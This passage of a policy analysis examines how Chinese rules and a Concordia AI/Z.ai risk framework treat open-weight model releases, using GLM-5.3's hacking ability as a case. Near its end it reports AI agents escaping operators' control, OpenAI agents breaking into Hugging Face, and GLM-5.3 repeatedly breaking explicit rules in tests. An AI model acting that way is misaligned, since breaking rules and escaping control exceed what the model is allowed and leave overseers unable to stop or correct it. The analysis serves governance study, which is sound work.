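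The Measures do not mention model weights. They exclude companies and research bodies that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a laboratory that only posted weights online would probably fall outside them. Another company that downloaded the weights and built a public chatbot in China would become the provider and take on the duties.

Under these rules, officials could suspend a hosted version of a model such as GLM-5.3 for mainland users within a day, but the Measures give them no clear power to stop the developer from uploading the weights to an American website, which it cannot undo. They may not need that power. Z.ai and its Chinese competitors run public services that depend on the regulator's goodwill, so they would find it hard to refuse an informal request to wait. Outsiders would probably not learn of such a request, which makes it difficult to know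 how free a Chinese developer's decision is.

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, addressed open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026. It recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on common rules. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November, summarises what the rules should cover. Developers should tell people about a model's risks and the security responsibilities that come with downloading it, and state which uses they prohibit. At one point Concordia AI and Z.ai attribute these recommendations to version 2.0 while citing version 3.0, so it is unclear how much was new in September.

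These duties would help a hospital or a small company use an open model responsibly, but would do little about someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 to attack that hospital. A list of prohibited uses is no easier to enforce than Meta's Llama licence. In this summary, TC260 does not recommend a level of danger above which a developer should keep the weights private, and its governance framework is guidance rather than law.

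Beijing might eventually go further. In July, a month before GLM-5.3, Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that researchers saw a growing tension between China's innovation strategy, which relies on open models, and the security risks of those models. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego thought China might make the same calculation as the United States and find the most capable models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". This was a forecast by outside analysts, not officials. GLM-5.3 then reached roughly the level that had worried them, and Z.ai still published it. Either officials had no objection, or they had not yet decided what to do about such a model.

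### How Concordia AI and Z.ai set a limit for open models

The November framework adapts the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. The July document contains "red lines", outcomes a developer must never allow, and "yellow lines", early warnings that the developer should strengthen its safeguards. They cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI.

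Many of the July document's safeguards, such as identity checks and API filters, require the developer to run the model. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore ask developers to judge an open model on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and supervision | Anyone can run it anywhere, including inside critical systems, and the developer cannot see them |
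| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm with it | Every kind of attacker gets it at once |
| Enabling capability | Which of its abilities make a particular harm possible | The relevant ability is the most that someone could get from the weights by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders get the model too and can adapt it to their own systems |

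The first three together determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to judge this as a whole rather than apply four separate tests.

They divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to an AI company's. An ordinary user cannot retrain a model the size of GLM-5.3, but can download a copy once a professional team has removed its refusals and uploaded it. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a danger just because few people have the skill to remove the refusals themselves.

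This is one reason an open model crosses a threshold in the framework at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The other is that a test of the model as released may not reveal its full ability. Suppose that Heron, the invented model, breaks into 12 practice networks with its refusals in place and 20 with them removed, and that its developer's limit for a closed model is 15. Heron passes if it is released behind an API that keeps the refusals in place. The developer could judge an open release by comparing the score of 20 with the limit of 15, or by keeping the score of 12 and lowering the limit.

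Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend both testing the altered model and lowering the threshold, but they do not explain how to combine them. If the developer lowers the threshold to allow for hidden ability and also uses the altered model's score of 20, it counts that ability twice. If it uses that score with the old threshold, it ignores the fact that more people will have the model. The clearest approach would be to measure the hidden ability by testing and lower the threshold only to account for wider access.

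According to the framework, the same model could be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, depending on each society's resilience, meaning how well it can defend itself once the weights are released. That is reasonable for a hosted service, which a company can offer in one country and not another, but an open release reaches all countries on the same day. A developer that judged the defences of large Chinese or American banks might approve a model that could cripple a rural hospital elsewhere. The framework does not settle whose resilience counts. Judging by the least protected would be cautious, but it would rule out many releases.

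### Where GLM-5.3 falls among the green, yellow and red zones

After weighing the four dimensions, a developer places its model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for harm | The developer publishes them |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with additional measures by the developer and hosting sites | The developer releases them in stages, limits who can have them, or offers an API while it decides |
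| Red | The model crosses a red line | The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Concordia AI and Z.ai present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of choosing between release channels, but they do not assign it to a zone. There is enough public evidence to attempt a rough placement.

The model scores badly on the first three dimensions. Anyone can download it, and according to Kumari, several developers released modified versions within days of its launch. It builds complete attacks about as often as a model that Anthropic in April considered too dangerous for general access. The evidence on resilience is mixed. Defenders had months to use Mythos Preview, and Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July. But thousands of the flaws Z.ai had found were still secret at launch, and many of them were presumably unfixed.

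GLM-5.3 therefore belonged at least in the yellow zone on 14 August, and Z.ai treated it that way by limiting access to a hosted service and selected partners. To publish the weights as a green model 11 days later, Z.ai would have needed evidence that the model posed an acceptable risk even with its refusals removed, but it published no such evidence. Later tests by Anthropic and Irregular make it harder to defend the conclusion that the risk was acceptable, though they do not show that GLM-5.3 crossed a red line.

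Z.ai could reply that it never moved the model to green, because staged release is one of the options in the yellow zone. If so, the zones restrict very little, because a developer could put any model short of a red line in yellow, offer it through an API for two weeks and then publish the weights, as it would for a green model. The yellow zone would be more useful if a developer had to say what it must learn during the delay and which results would lead it to keep the weights private.

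The framework's rule that scrutiny should depend on how an open model compares with the best closed ones is also hard to apply to GLM-5.3. Z.ai's scores put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of the best closed models on CyberGym but well behind them on ExploitBench. A developer that wanted to save time could cite the ExploitBench result to justify lighter tests.

One recommendation that fits this case well is that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they make an important change to a model's training, tools or form of release. GLM-5.3 had the same base as GLM-5.2 but was far better at hacking, so GLM-5.2's results would have been badly misleading.

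### The limits of a framework written with a developer

Companies that publish their best models rarely agree that open models should face stricter limits than closed ones. Z.ai's concession is more credible because it could cost the company money. Researchers outside the company also commented on the draft, including Stephen Casper, whose work has exposed weak safeguards in open models.

Still, Z.ai helped to write the standard by which others may judge its releases, and chose one of those releases as an example of good practice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* relies on Z.ai's own launch statement of 14 August for the claim that the company published that model's weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But Z.ai wrote the statement before the evaluation period was over, so it is evidence of Z.ai's plans, not its findings. Concordia AI is a separate organisation,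 but by November it was hardly a detached observer. Wagner, who had praised the delay in August, is among the people the two organisations thank for their advice.

The framework contains no numerical limits of its own. It refers readers to the red lines in the July document and calls for a wider margin of safety for open models, without saying how wide. Two developers could test the same model, agree on every result and still put it in different zones. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept that developers will reach different conclusions, depending on how much risk they tolerate. They also say shared thresholds are urgently needed, and they were well placed to propose at least one, such as a maximum number of complete attacks on ExploitBench for the green zone.

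The list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Concordia AI and Z.ai say they have seen no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. They are right that the best-known escapes of 2026 involved closed models. The Straits Times reports that there was no evidence of agents powered by Chinese AI escaping their operators' control.

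But the argument that open release affects the risk of losing control does not depend on open models being more likely to misbehave. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could shut them down and pause its training. If copies of an open model did the same from rented servers around the world, its developer could do neither. GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke explicit rules in Irregular's tests, which did no harm but is an early sign that operators cannot assume models will follow instructions. The framework is also inconsistent, because it adopts the July document's red lines on loss of control but excludes loss of control from the risks that developers are to look for.

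Nobody enforces the framework. Z.ai did not promise in it to keep a red model's weights private, and a developer can move a model from one zone to another without any outside body's agreement. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are published, the framework can only leave the response to hosting sites and other companies. TC260 could write the three zones into a national standard, but Chinese regulators could not hold a developer to it without a rule that clearly covers publishing weights.
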